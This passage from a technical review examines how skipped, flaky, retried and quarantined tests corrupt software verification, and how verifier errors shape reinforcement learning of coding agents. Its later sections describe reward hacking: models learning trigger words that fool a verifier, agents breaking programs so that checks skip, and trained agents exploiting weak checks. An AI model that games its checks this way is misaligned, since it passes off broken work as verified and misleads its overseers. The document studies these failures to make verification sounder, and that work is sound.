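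The rule for pass-to-pass tests is lenient. A patch that fixed the bug but made all of these tests skip would still count as resolving the task, even though no test had checked whether the rest of the program still worked.

The table describes what happens after the parser has read the log, but the parser itself can change a result. Maven, a build tool for Java, does not print the names of tests that pass, so the harness runs each test separately and records a pass if Maven reports that the build succeeded. If Maven skips the test and the build still succeeds, the harness records the skip as a pass. In pytest, an unexpected pass can count as a failure, because the basic pytest parser has no category for this result and the test is missing from the table.

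Checks outside a test suite can have the same problem. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls a check "vacuous" if it passes whenever the thing it examines is missing. An agent could pass such a check by deleting the file it was supposed to correct.

Researchers examined their own catalogue of agent workflows and found 47 faulty checks, even though the checks had already been reviewed. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it examined only citations that matched a pattern built from a list of genuine references. An invented case from an unknown series of law reports did not match the pattern, so the check accepted it without examining it.

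### When broken code is more likely to skip its tests

Skips do the most harm when they happen mainly to bad code. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, found this pattern in a publicly used AI agent that builds interactive products from written requests. Some automated checks read each build's source code, while runtime checks load the build in a browser and test how it behaves. If a build seemed unsafe to test in a browser, the system skipped most of its runtime checks and recorded them as passes.

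Xu classed a build as broken if an AI judge had rejected it or a user had reported that it did not work. A build was acceptable if it had passed the judge, gone public and drawn no complaints. Across four samples, the system skipped runtime checks on 144 of 895 broken builds (16.1%) but on 1 of 972 acceptable builds. The rate for broken builds was between 15.6% and 16.6% in every sample. However, the four samples do not independently confirm the result, because they all came from the same system over a short period and may share some builds.

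The effect on detection is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of broken builds on which a check does not run, and d the share of broken builds it catches when it does run. A skipped check catches nothing, so:

share of broken builds caught = (1 − s) × d

Suppose a check catches 90% of the broken builds it runs on, and the system skips it on one broken build in six. The check then catches 5/6 × 90% = 75% of all broken builds, so the false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 25%. The false rejection rate hardly changes, because the system almost never skips the check on acceptable builds. J therefore falls by about 0.15.

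Even a perfect check could catch only 1 − s of the broken builds, which is about 84% in Xu's data. Adding more runtime checks does not raise this limit if the system skips all of them on the same builds. One runtime check avoided this problem because it checked for script errors while the page loaded, so it ran on every build in the main sample of 550.

But improving s doesn't help if d is zero. Another check was supposed to detect blank screens, but it caught none of the 90 builds that people had labelled as blank.

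The overall skip rate can make the problem look much smaller than it is. If 5% of all builds were broken and the system skipped runtime checks at the rates Xu found, it would skip them on only about 0.9% of all builds. A team might reasonably ignore such a small number, even though one in six broken builds would go through without those checks.

A skipped check can also be evidence that a build is broken. Of the 145 builds with skipped checks in Xu's four samples, 144 were broken. Treating each skip as a warning would by itself have given a J of about 0.16. Only 2 of the 13 checks Xu examined clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones, with J values of 0.22 and 0.17.

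## When does ignoring, retrying or quarantining a failure hide real faults?

A skipped check produces no evidence. Teams also set aside failures they have seen, because flaky tests raise so many false alarms and each one can hold up somebody's work. They may ignore the failure, run the test again and accept a pass, or quarantine the test, which means keeping it out of the pass/fail decision until someone repairs it. All of these reduce false rejections, but they can also lead to a false acceptance when the fault is real.

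### Carrying on despite a failure

A developer needs no policy or tool to ignore a failure. They recognise the name of a troublesome test in the log, decide that their change didn't cause the failure, and merge the change. According to *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of research papers and practitioners' writing, some developers do this deliberately, after considering the implications. This saves the time they would have spent on a false alarm. But Micco reported that people at Google commonly ignored legitimate failures in flaky tests too, because they had seen so many false ones.

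A build that is already failing also hides new faults, since a second failure doesn't change its status. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026) examined streaks of failing runs among nearly 31 million runs of automated GitHub workflows, not all of which run tests. Most streaks ended within hours, but the one in five that lasted more than a day made up 92% of the time that workflows spent failing. Three in five streaks with several failing runs received new commits while the workflow was still failing. The paper also summarises a study of individual tests in 27 projects. Only four projects had tests that kept failing over several commits, but these episodes accounted for 42.9% of the test failures.

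Developers who carry on after a failure may often be right that their own commit did not cause it. A third of the streaks on GitHub began without any change to the repository, and two fifths ended without one.

*The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* (Rahman and Rigby, 2018) compared test results with crash reports from Firefox users. Builds that passed every test had a median of 2 crash reports. Builds with at least one failing test had a median of 508 for Beta versions and 291 for Production versions. Builds with flaky tests had medians of 514 for Beta and 234 for Production. Builds with tests that had failed often in the past had the highest medians, 585 for Beta and 780 for Production.

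These differences don't prove that releasing builds with failing tests caused the crashes. The number of crash reports depends on how many people use a build and for how long, so the median of 2 for builds that passed every test may partly reflect low use. A large, risky change can also break a test through one bug and crash the browser through another. A stronger comparison would match builds by number of users and size of change, then check whether the crashes came from code that the failing tests covered.

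### Retrying until a test passes

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, automatically reruns a failed test up to five times, according to *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023). If any rerun passes, the CI system labels the test flaky and lets the build continue, so only a test that fails six times in a row blocks the build.

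Chromium probably could not manage without a rule that passes a test if it succeeds on a retry. In 10,000 consecutive builds, every build had at least one test that failed and then passed. If first failures had counted, all of them would have failed, although only 2,415 contained a test that failed every time.

Many developers also rerun builds by hand. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), which covers 1,960 Java projects, more than two thirds of the rerun builds analysed showed flaky behaviour. Developers choose which builds to rerun, so this proportion can't be applied to all failures.

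Retrying a test can hide a real fault. Suppose a test is run three times and each run fails with probability f, independently of the others. If one pass is enough, the verifier rejects the code only when all three runs fail, which has probability f³. Under a majority rule, it rejects the code when at least two runs fail, and under an all-must-pass rule, when at least one does. The table compares a test that fails in 5% of runs on correct code with one that fails in 30% of runs because of a real fault. J is the share of faults caught minus the share of correct code rejected.

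| Rule | Chance of rejection | Correct code rejected (f = 5%) | Real fault caught (f = 30%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | f | 5% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Any of three passes | f³ | 0.0125% | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| Majority of three | 3f² − 2f³ | 0.725% | 21.6% | 0.21 |
| All three pass | 1 − (1 − f)³ | 14.3% | 65.7% | 0.51 |

Accepting a build if any run passes reduces false rejections by a factor of 400, but it catches only one eleventh as many of these faults. With Chromium's six runs, a fault that shows 30% of the time would block a build in only 0.07% of cases, and one that shows 90% of the time would get through almost half the time. Only faults that show in every run are always caught, so retrying mostly hides problems such as race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of different parts of a program.

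The all-must-pass rule does badly in a suite with many flaky tests, even though it looks best for a single test. Suppose a suite has 20 tests that each wrongly fail in 5% of runs, and the team applies the same rule to each test. One run would accept 36% of correct patches, any-pass 99.8%, majority 86% and all-must-pass only 5%. If an incorrect patch also makes one otherwise stable test fail in 30% of runs, J is 0.11 for one run, 0.03 for any-pass, 0.19 for majority and 0.03 for all-must-pass. Any-pass scores low because it accepts almost every patch, and all-must-pass because it rejects almost every patch. The majority rule does best in this example but would still miss most of the faults.

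Real runs are often not independent. If an overloaded machine makes the first run fail, an immediate retry on the same machine may fail too, so any-pass rejects more correct code than the table shows. Dependence can also help catch faults, because a bug triggered by something that stays the same across runs, such as how the program was compiled, may make all three fail.

Unlimited retries are riskier. A developer or agent who can rerun a build until it passes is using the any-pass rule with no limit on the number of runs. A build with a fault that breaks 90% of runs has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Retries also delay failure reports. Micco gives the example of a 15-minute test that reports a failure only after failing three times in a row, so a developer who has broken it finds out after 45 minutes.

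A team can retry a failing test without counting a later pass as success. *add --flaky_test_attempts=3, fail the pipeline when a test is flaky*, a change to the CI scripts of the build tool Bazel, gives a failing test up to three attempts but fails the pipeline even if a later attempt passes. The verdict is the same as with one run, but the extra attempts show developers whether the test failed on every attempt or only some.

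The software company Camunda takes a similar approach to flaky tests that a pull request introduces. According to Camunda's *Flaky Test Gate (sticky alerts)*, rerunning the tests does not clear the alert by itself. The pull request's author must first change the flaky test and then get three clean runs. This check is still fairly weak, because a test that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of passing three times in a row.

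### Putting a test in quarantine

Once a test is quarantined, its failures no longer block anyone. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* reports that quarantining a test and then fixing it is the strategy practitioners discuss most.

Companies differ on who may quarantine a test and whether a quarantined test keeps running. The table draws on GitLab's *Test Quarantine Process*, Slack's *Handling Flaky Tests at Scale*, a 2024 account by Uber, and Atlassian's article on its flaky-test system.

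| Company | Who quarantines a test | Does it keep running? | How does it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A tool or an employee proposes it, and the team that owns the test reviews it | Not normally in CI | After more than 100 clean local runs and a repair of the cause, or after the team replaces it |
| Slack | A script disables the test and approves its own change | No | At first, developers had to re-enable it |
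| Uber | An automatic analyser, using recent results | On the main branch, but often not on proposed changes | After a set number of passes in a row |
| Atlassian | An automatic detector | Yes, in branch builds, scheduled jobs or separate pipelines | After it stays healthy for a set period |

Quarantine can unblock a lot of work. Before Slack automated its process, only about 20% of builds passed on the main branch of its mobile apps, and a developer needed about 28 minutes to investigate each test failure. Seven months later, 96% of builds passed. Atlassian says its system has recovered more than 22,000 builds. But the pass rate would rise even if some of the quarantined failures were real. Slack's script disabled any test after a single failure, even one that failed consistently.

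Slack first tried running every test and deleting flaky tests' failures from the results. This system treated any test without enough history as flaky, so a new test could be broken on the main branch while the build stayed green. When a developer's attempt to repair a test didn't work, the system also hid that failure, so the developer saw a green mark and closed the ticket.

When Slack's developers came back to a disabled test, the recorded failure was sometimes out of date or hard to reproduce, or the feature had changed. Slack therefore planned to rerun disabled tests regularly and restore those that had become stable.

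Uber notes that if CI skips a flaky test, an attempted repair may break the test completely without anyone noticing. Engineers can therefore tag a change so that CI runs the test on it. Tests marked "critical" always run, and some others, such as integration tests, run without blocking the change. Uber's system was detecting about 1,000 flaky tests among the 600,000 in its Go code, or roughly 0.17%. The harm from excluding even this small share depends on what the tests check and whether other tests cover the same behaviour.

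How long a test stays quarantined also matters. GitLab allows three days for a quick quarantine and three months for a longer one. After that, a tool proposes deleting the test, and the owning team must approve the deletion. This prevents the build-up of long-disabled tests that Kim and colleagues found in Java projects, but deletion makes the loss of coverage permanent. An example policy from Datadog, which sells a tool for managing flaky tests, quarantines a test automatically and disables it if nobody has fixed it after 30 days.

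GitLab's *Flaky tests* gives teams 24 hours to repair the flaky test files that block the most work. After that, the matter becomes a production incident. The document tells engineers to "Lean hard on the agents" to write the fixes. Mozilla has both repaired and disabled intermittently failing tests. In *Intermittent oranges and when to disable the related test case* (2017), a Mozilla employee counted more than 420 fixed bugs about intermittent failures in about nine months, and at least 211 that ended with the test or job disabled in some form.

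Repeated passes are weak evidence that a test is ready to leave quarantine. A test that still fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing 100 times in a row. GitLab therefore requires the team not only to get 100 passing runs, but also to find and fix the cause and watch the test for a week afterwards. These extra steps are especially useful because the 100 runs take place on a developer's own machine, which may not reproduce the conditions that made the test fail in CI.

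Developers disagree about whether quarantine is a good idea. One interviewee in Habchi and colleagues' study warned that developers could abuse it and "suddenly the number of tests goes down". Another objected that quarantine ignores a possible bug without further investigation. That concern is reasonable, since 6% of the repaired flaky-test reports at SAP involved a real bug in the database.

GitLab, Slack, Uber and Atlassian describe their policies or count the builds and hours saved, but don't report how many faults reach users while the test that would have caught them is in quarantine. The closest figure comes from Apple, where Haben and colleagues report that a system for scoring and ranking flaky tests reduced flakiness with a loss of less than 1% in fault detection.

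### Why a flaky test's failures still matter

The Chromium results suggest that the loss can be much larger when a tool is used to flag unreliable tests. Haben and colleagues collected the results of about 200,000 tests in 10,000 consecutive Linux builds from March to December 2022. They called a failure "flaky" if the test passed on a rerun in the same build and "fault-triggering" if all the reruns failed.

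The researchers then trained a predictor to recognise flaky tests from the words in their source code. The word "wait", for example, may suggest that a test depends on timing. They trained the predictor on the first 8,000 builds and tested it on 217,503 flaky failures and 2,320 fault-triggering failures from the last 2,000 builds.

The classifier did very well by the usual measures, since 99.2% of the failures it labelled flaky were flaky and it recognised 98.9% of all flaky failures. But it also labelled 1,768 of the 2,320 fault-triggering failures (76.2%) as flaky. If Chromium had used it to decide which failures to ignore, developers would have dismissed about three quarters of the failures that had persisted through every rerun.

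The predictor's high precision of 99.2% is misleading because about 98.9% of the failures in the test data were flaky. A program that labelled every failure flaky would have had almost the same precision without detecting any faults. The predictor's J is only about 0.23.

Recognising flaky tests more reliably would not solve the whole problem, because flaky tests also catch real faults. Of the 2,343 tests that failed consistently in at least one build, 897 (38.3%) were flaky in another. Haben and colleagues write that flaky tests reveal more than a third of all regression faults (bugs that break something that used to work). However, the 38.3% is a share of tests rather than faults, and one fault can make many tests fail.

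In 1,766 (73%) of the 2,415 builds with consistent failures, every test that failed consistently had been flaky in some other build. A team that ignored all those tests would have had no warning from the suite in any of the 1,766 builds.

The main argument for classifying failures instead of tests is that a label on a test applies to everything the test reports, including real bugs. Classifying each failure separately makes it possible to use details of that run, such as how long the test took and what error it produced.

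*230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) gives some reason to think that flaky failures can be recognised by comparing them with earlier ones. In 22 open-source Java projects, flaky failures were often repetitive, so a new one was likely to match an earlier failure of the same test or a different one. Chromium's 76% is the share of fault-triggering failures that the predictor labelled flaky, and many of those came from tests with no known history of flakiness. The paper incorrectly describes it as the share of faults that a team would miss by ignoring all failures of flaky tests.

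Haben and colleagues also trained two models on individual failures instead of tests. The rates in the table come from their results, and J is calculated from those rates.

| What the model learned from | Flaky failures flagged as real | Fault-triggering failures dismissed as flaky | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, using their code | 1.1% | 76.2% | 0.23 |
| Failures, using the test's code | 8.7% | 20.3% | 0.71 |
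| Failures, also using running time and history of flakiness | 1.3% | 42.3% | 0.56 |

Both failure-based models missed fewer faults, but both would be hard to use. The second model in the table would have sent developers about 18,900 false alarms from the last 2,000 builds. The third would have sent about 2,800, but it dismissed twice as many real failures. Haben and colleagues prefer the third by their own measure, which gives more weight to the very large number of flaky failures, but they consider neither good enough for Chromium. The results come from one project and one operating system, and the 76.2% figure is a share of failures, which may differ from the share of faults.

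At Mozilla, a team of "sheriffs" examines failures on the main Firefox branches and decides whether each is a regression or an intermittent failure, according to *Sheriffed intermittent failures*. The sheriffs record the intermittent ones, so the test stays in use and its next failure is examined too. Under the *Sheriffing/Test Disabling Policy*, a test needs escalation if, for example, its bug report has collected more than 100 failures in 30 days.

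A program can make a similar choice by comparing costs. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) proposes estimating the probability p that a failure is flaky, then either rerunning the job or sending the failure to a developer. The framework uses three costs: c_fp for rerunning a persistent failure, c_fn for sending a flaky failure to a developer, and c_auto for the rerun itself. Rerunning is then the cheaper choice when

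p ≥ (c_fp + c_auto) / (c_fp + c_fn)

Suppose a rerun delays the report of a real failure by 15 minutes, a developer needs 28 minutes to investigate a flaky failure, and each rerun has overhead equivalent to 1 minute. The system should then rerun the job if the failure has at least a 37% chance of being flaky.

None of the three costs covers a real fault when the test passes on the rerun. The Chromium study also misses these faults, because both take their labels from reruns. If a race condition in the product makes a test fail once and the second attempt passes, the failure is recorded as flaky and the rerun counts as the right decision.

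## What do unreliable tests do to an agent trained on their results?

An agent in training may make many thousands of attempts, and every wrong test verdict becomes a wrong reward. What the agent learns from that reward depends on the other verdicts in the same comparison and on whether the same error recurs.

### From verdicts to a training signal

A coding agent is built on a language model, which writes text and commands one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

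Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, scores attempts against each other. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i with reward r_i gets an "advantage":

advantage_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable.

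If an agent makes eight wrong attempts at fixing a bug and the verifier rejects them all, every reward is 0 and so is the average. All the advantages are then 0 (software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), so the group gives no learning signal.

If one of the eight wrong attempts passes by chance, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The lucky attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. Training pushes the model towards the lucky attempt just as strongly as if it had been the group's only correct solution.

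False acceptances can often affect training on tasks that are too hard for the agent. If the verifier accepts wrong code at random 5% of the time, a group of eight wrong attempts has a 34% chance of containing at least one false acceptance. Training then reinforces a randomly accepted wrong attempt on a task that should have taught the agent nothing.

Random test failures mostly prevent an agent from learning from its correct attempts. If only one attempt in a group of eight is correct and a flaky test rejects it, all the rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing from its one success. With a suite of 1,000 tests that each fail wrongly in 0.1% of runs, this would happen to 63% of groups with one correct attempt. If all eight attempts are correct and one fails by chance, normalizing the rewards within the group gives the rejected attempt −2.65 and the others +0.38, so training moves the model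 away from a good solution.

### Why random errors mostly weaken the signal

A wrong verdict can push the model in the wrong direction, but random errors favour no particular kind of code, so their effects tend to cancel over many groups of attempts. The errors still weaken the training signal. On average, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 minus the false rejection rate and an incorrect one earns the false acceptance rate, so the difference between them is Youden's index J instead of the 1 that a perfect verifier would give.

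Flaky failures that are unrelated to the code can shrink J but can't make it negative. Let f be the chance that a flaky failure spoils a run, and a the share of incorrect patches that the tests would accept in a clean run. The verifier accepts correct patches with probability 1 − f and incorrect ones with probability (1 − f) × a, leaving aside bugs that slip through because the test that catches them passes by luck. So

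J = (1 − f) × (1 − a)

This is never below zero. Skipped tests that count as passes raise a instead of f.

Rad and colleagues worked out what J implies for a whole training run. They write p for the probability that the model produces an incorrect solution to a task, and treat training as a smooth process in which p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so whether p tends to rise or fall depends on the sign of J. When J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the agent improves. When J is zero, training tends neither to raise nor to lower p. When J is negative, p rises and training makes the agent worse.

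Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They flipped correct verdicts at fixed rates, trained for 1,410 steps, and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after training |
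|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The boundary is at J = 0, as predicted. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than uninformative almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems. But at J = 0.3 the two settings gave different results, so J alone doesn't determine how fast an agent learns.

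### Where normalisation and clipping change the picture

The difference comes partly from dividing by the standard deviation, σ. Gupta and Joshi point out that J scales the signal exactly only if the training procedure subtracts the average without also dividing by σ. Rad and colleagues show that with the division, the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect attempts is J / σ, and σ depends on how often the verifier accepts.

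The formula makes it possible to calculate how much of the error-free gap survives. The table assumes large groups and compares two verifiers that both have J = 0.9:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Signal left with 10% false rejections | Signal left with 10% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 69% | 94% |

On a hard task, a pass is rare, so it gets a large advantage. False acceptances make passes common, which shrinks the advantage that real successes get. On an easy task, failures are the informative results, and false rejections obscure them by adding correct solutions to the failures. This reasoning is consistent with Rad and colleagues' results at J = 0.3. Their model began with about 13% of its solutions correct. At that level, the gap in advantage between correct and incorrect solutions is more than twice as large when all the errors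 are false rejections as when they are all false acceptances.

This also suggests that flaky tests may do more harm late in training, when the agent already solves most of its tasks. This fits Rad and colleagues' theory, in which the share of incorrect solutions after a long time t falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects correct code, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

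Because GRPO uses clipping, a wrong verdict that reverses the sign of an attempt's advantage doesn't exactly undo a right one. Clipping limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model, by comparing each token's new probability with its probability when the agent generated the attempt. The limit depends on the sign of the advantage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) set the limits so that the objective stopped rewarding increases beyond 1.28 times the old probability when the advantage was positive, and decreases below 0.80 times the old probability when it was negative. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has little effect when the training steps are small.

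The software that applies the updates also distorts the signal. Adam, a common choice, rescales each update according to the size of recent ones, so a signal at 70% of its normal strength doesn't necessarily produce a step 70% as long.

### Errors that hit one attempt or the whole group

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it matters whether an error affects one attempt or all of them. Plesner and colleagues tested this with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that have three tests each. They trained on 374 problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. They then reversed test results, from pass to fail or from fail to pass, in four ways:

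- Single-test flips reverse the result of one test on one attempt.
- Whole-attempt flips reverse every test result for one attempt.
- Shared-test flips reverse one test's result for every attempt in the group.
- Whole-group flips reverse every result in the group.

The table gives the best validation score that the model Qwen3 8B reached when 10% of the results were flipped. Plesner and colleagues always measured this score with the correct tests. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs with different random seeds.

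| Error during training | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.900 ± 0.010 |
| Shared-test flips | 2 | 0.893 ± 0.003 |
| Whole-group flips | 6 | 0.891 ± 0.015 |
| Whole-attempt flips | 2 | 0.864 ± 0.011 |
| Single-test flips | 2 | 0.854 ± 0.013 |

All four kinds of flip have the same error rates and the same J, 0.8, but errors in individual attempts lowered performance by about four points, while errors shared by the group lowered it by less than one. The exact differences are uncertain because three of the rows have two runs each. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with errors in individual attempts (0.866 and 0.875, against 0.905 without errors). For that model, though, single-test flips did less harm than the other kind of individual error, and each result comes from one run.

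Plesner and colleagues ran enough repetitions to calculate intervals only for whole-group flips. These compare the average of two late evaluations with the same average for clean training:

| Share of groups flipped | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The results at 20% are compatible with both no loss and a loss of nearly three points. The intervals cover variation between training runs evaluated on the same 90 validation problems, but not the uncertainty from using so few problems.

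Simple algebra partly explains why whole-group flips do little damage. If every reward r in a group becomes 1 − r, every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. When this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 10%, nine groups push the model the right way for each one that pushes it the wrong way, and the average advantage is 80% of the correct one.

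Errors in individual verdicts change which attempts look best. In the earlier example of eight wrong attempts, suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If all eight verdicts flip together, the rewards are still equal and give no signal. If each verdict flips independently with a 10% chance, 57% of such groups will contain at least one wrong attempt that passes, and that attempt will usually get a large advantage.

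The high scores in these experiments warrant some caution because the models could learn the required code format from a reliable signal, however noisy the test results were. An attempt that didn't present its code in that format lost a quarter of a point, and the flips never changed this penalty. Even with half of all groups flipped, Qwen3 8B's best score averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training.

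### Which structure do real faults resemble?

Plesner and colleagues injected artificial errors, so matching those errors to the faults found in CI is an inference. The table also assumes that a patch must pass every required test to earn a reward.

| Fault | Likely effect on a group | Closest experimental error |
|---|---|---|
| A flaky test fails separately on each run | Some correct attempts are rejected | Whole-attempt flips, but in one direction only |
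| One machine crashes | One attempt is rejected | Whole-attempt flips, but in one direction only |
| An outage lasts for the whole group | All attempts are rejected, so there is no signal | None, because the signal disappears instead of reversing |
| A required test is permanently broken | All attempts are rejected every time | Shared-test flips, but permanent and in one direction |
| A skipped test always counts as a pass | The same bugs are accepted every time | None |

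On this reading, ordinary flaky tests cause the more harmful kind of random error, because they affect some attempts and not others. A total outage wastes computing time but doesn't give the agent a false signal. An outage that begins halfway through a group is worse, because the attempts that ran earlier will look better than the rest even if they aren't.

The effect of a permanently broken test depends on how the reward is calculated. If the agent is rewarded only when every test passes, it can't learn anything from the task. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the broken test lowers every score by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the difference.

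Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a task came up. They say their experiments don't model persistent blind spots, which would include a test that never runs.

### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

Systematic errors differ from random ones because an agent can change how often they occur. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used arithmetic questions, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, instead of programming because they could check every answer exactly. They trained models against deliberately faulty verifiers, some of which accepted any answer containing a particular word, and then tested the models on 500 new questions.

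| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

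Before training, the two models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of the questions correctly under the sampling setting used in training. Random errors therefore left most of the improvement intact, even at a rate of 50%, although OLMo3-7B lost 13.5 points to random rejections. The "python" fault left both models far worse than before training.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the models behaved differently when they used them. A model that learned to write "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually did the sum correctly, while one that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word triggers. Common triggers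 with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse, and common ones with a positive value usually made it level off too early. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out.

Measuring a verifier before training would not have revealed these outcomes. At the start, few answers contained the trigger, so the false acceptance rate was low and J was well above zero. The false acceptance rate then rose as the model learned. Egashira and colleagues also changed the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of accepted errors, yet the models ended up worse because the verifier rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low.

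Whether a model learns to exploit a fault in the verifier also depends on the model's habits and on how reliably the fault works. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and so never discovered the fault. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and they trained almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

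Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and training was slower but still worked. A test with a tight time limit may have a similar effect by rejecting correct but slow patches. An agent could respond by writing faster code, which would usually be harmless.

### A leaky test suite that did little damage

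Egashira and colleagues introduced their faults deliberately, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and they accept some wrong programs, the same ones every time.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, varying only the tests. Five runs used the original tests, and five used a stricter set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. But on new problems, scored with the stricter tests, the models trained on the stricter tests led by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small.

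The leaky tests did not produce a better model, although they appeared to when judged by training reward alone. They also did little measurable harm. False acceptances made up about 15% of rewarded attempts at both the beginning and the end of training, so the model wasn't learning to produce more of them. Zhang checked all 2,821 false acceptances and found that 48% contained wrong code. The rest had other explanations, such as a faulty test in the stricter set. The untrained model already made most of the same characteristic mistakes.

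The results probably differ from those of the "python" experiment because one word fooled Egashira and colleagues' verifier on every question there, so each success strengthened the same habit. In MBPP, each leaky test accepts particular mistakes on one problem, and those mistakes don't help on the next. When correct and wrong programs both pass, they also get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. However, in 12% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was wrong, so only wrong code was rewarded.

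Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and the gap stayed within the 1.5-point margin. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the tasks were short exercises. A larger agent trained for longer might find patterns that these models missed.

### When can an agent learn to cause a skip?

The agent doesn't cause most skips. If a library is missing from the container, the same test skips on every attempt, whether or not the code is correct. The verifier then misses certain bugs on that task, like one of Zhang's leaky suites, but the agent gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

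An agent can learn to cause test skips if its actions affect whether a test is skipped and the verifier counts the skip as a pass or ignores it. The agent must also occasionally cause skips without being trained to, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. The risk is greatest if the same behaviour works on many tasks.

Suppose one of eight wrong attempts breaks the program so badly that a check can't run, and the verifier accepts it. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as one that passed by luck. But a lucky pass would go to a different attempt next time, whereas the agent earns the reward again whenever it breaks the program this way.

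The system that Xu studied skipped runtime checks on 16% of broken builds and almost no acceptable ones. If an agent were trained on such verdicts, the skip would act as a trigger with a strongly negative conditional advantage, because nearly every build that caused it was broken. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed when triggers of this kind were common. Xu's study did not involve training, so the effect on an agent is only a prediction.

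Trained agents have learned to earn rewards by exploiting weaknesses in the way their work is checked, as *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports for coding tasks.

### Can more computing make up for noise?

According to Rad and colleagues, random errors slow training down but don't change where it ends, as long as J is above zero. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If they are right, a team could pay for more computing instead of repairing its tests.

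*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more attempts per problem can make up for grading errors. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with false acceptances and false rejections added to the grading. Increasing the number of attempts did not close the accuracy gap these errors caused, and each increase in computing helped less than the one before.

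The two results conflict less than they appear to, because adding attempts and adding steps have different effects. More attempts per problem make the group's average and standard deviation more precise, but the expected gap between correct and incorrect attempts is still J / σ, so the model doesn't move much further at each step. Rad and colleagues' prediction is about more steps. Their experiment doesn't settle whether it holds, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind.

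The loss can also become permanent because many teams add a training penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, training then stops where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J moves that point closer to the original model. Gupta and Joshi suggest this may partly explain why one study with such a penalty found losses of up to 30.7 points from random errors.

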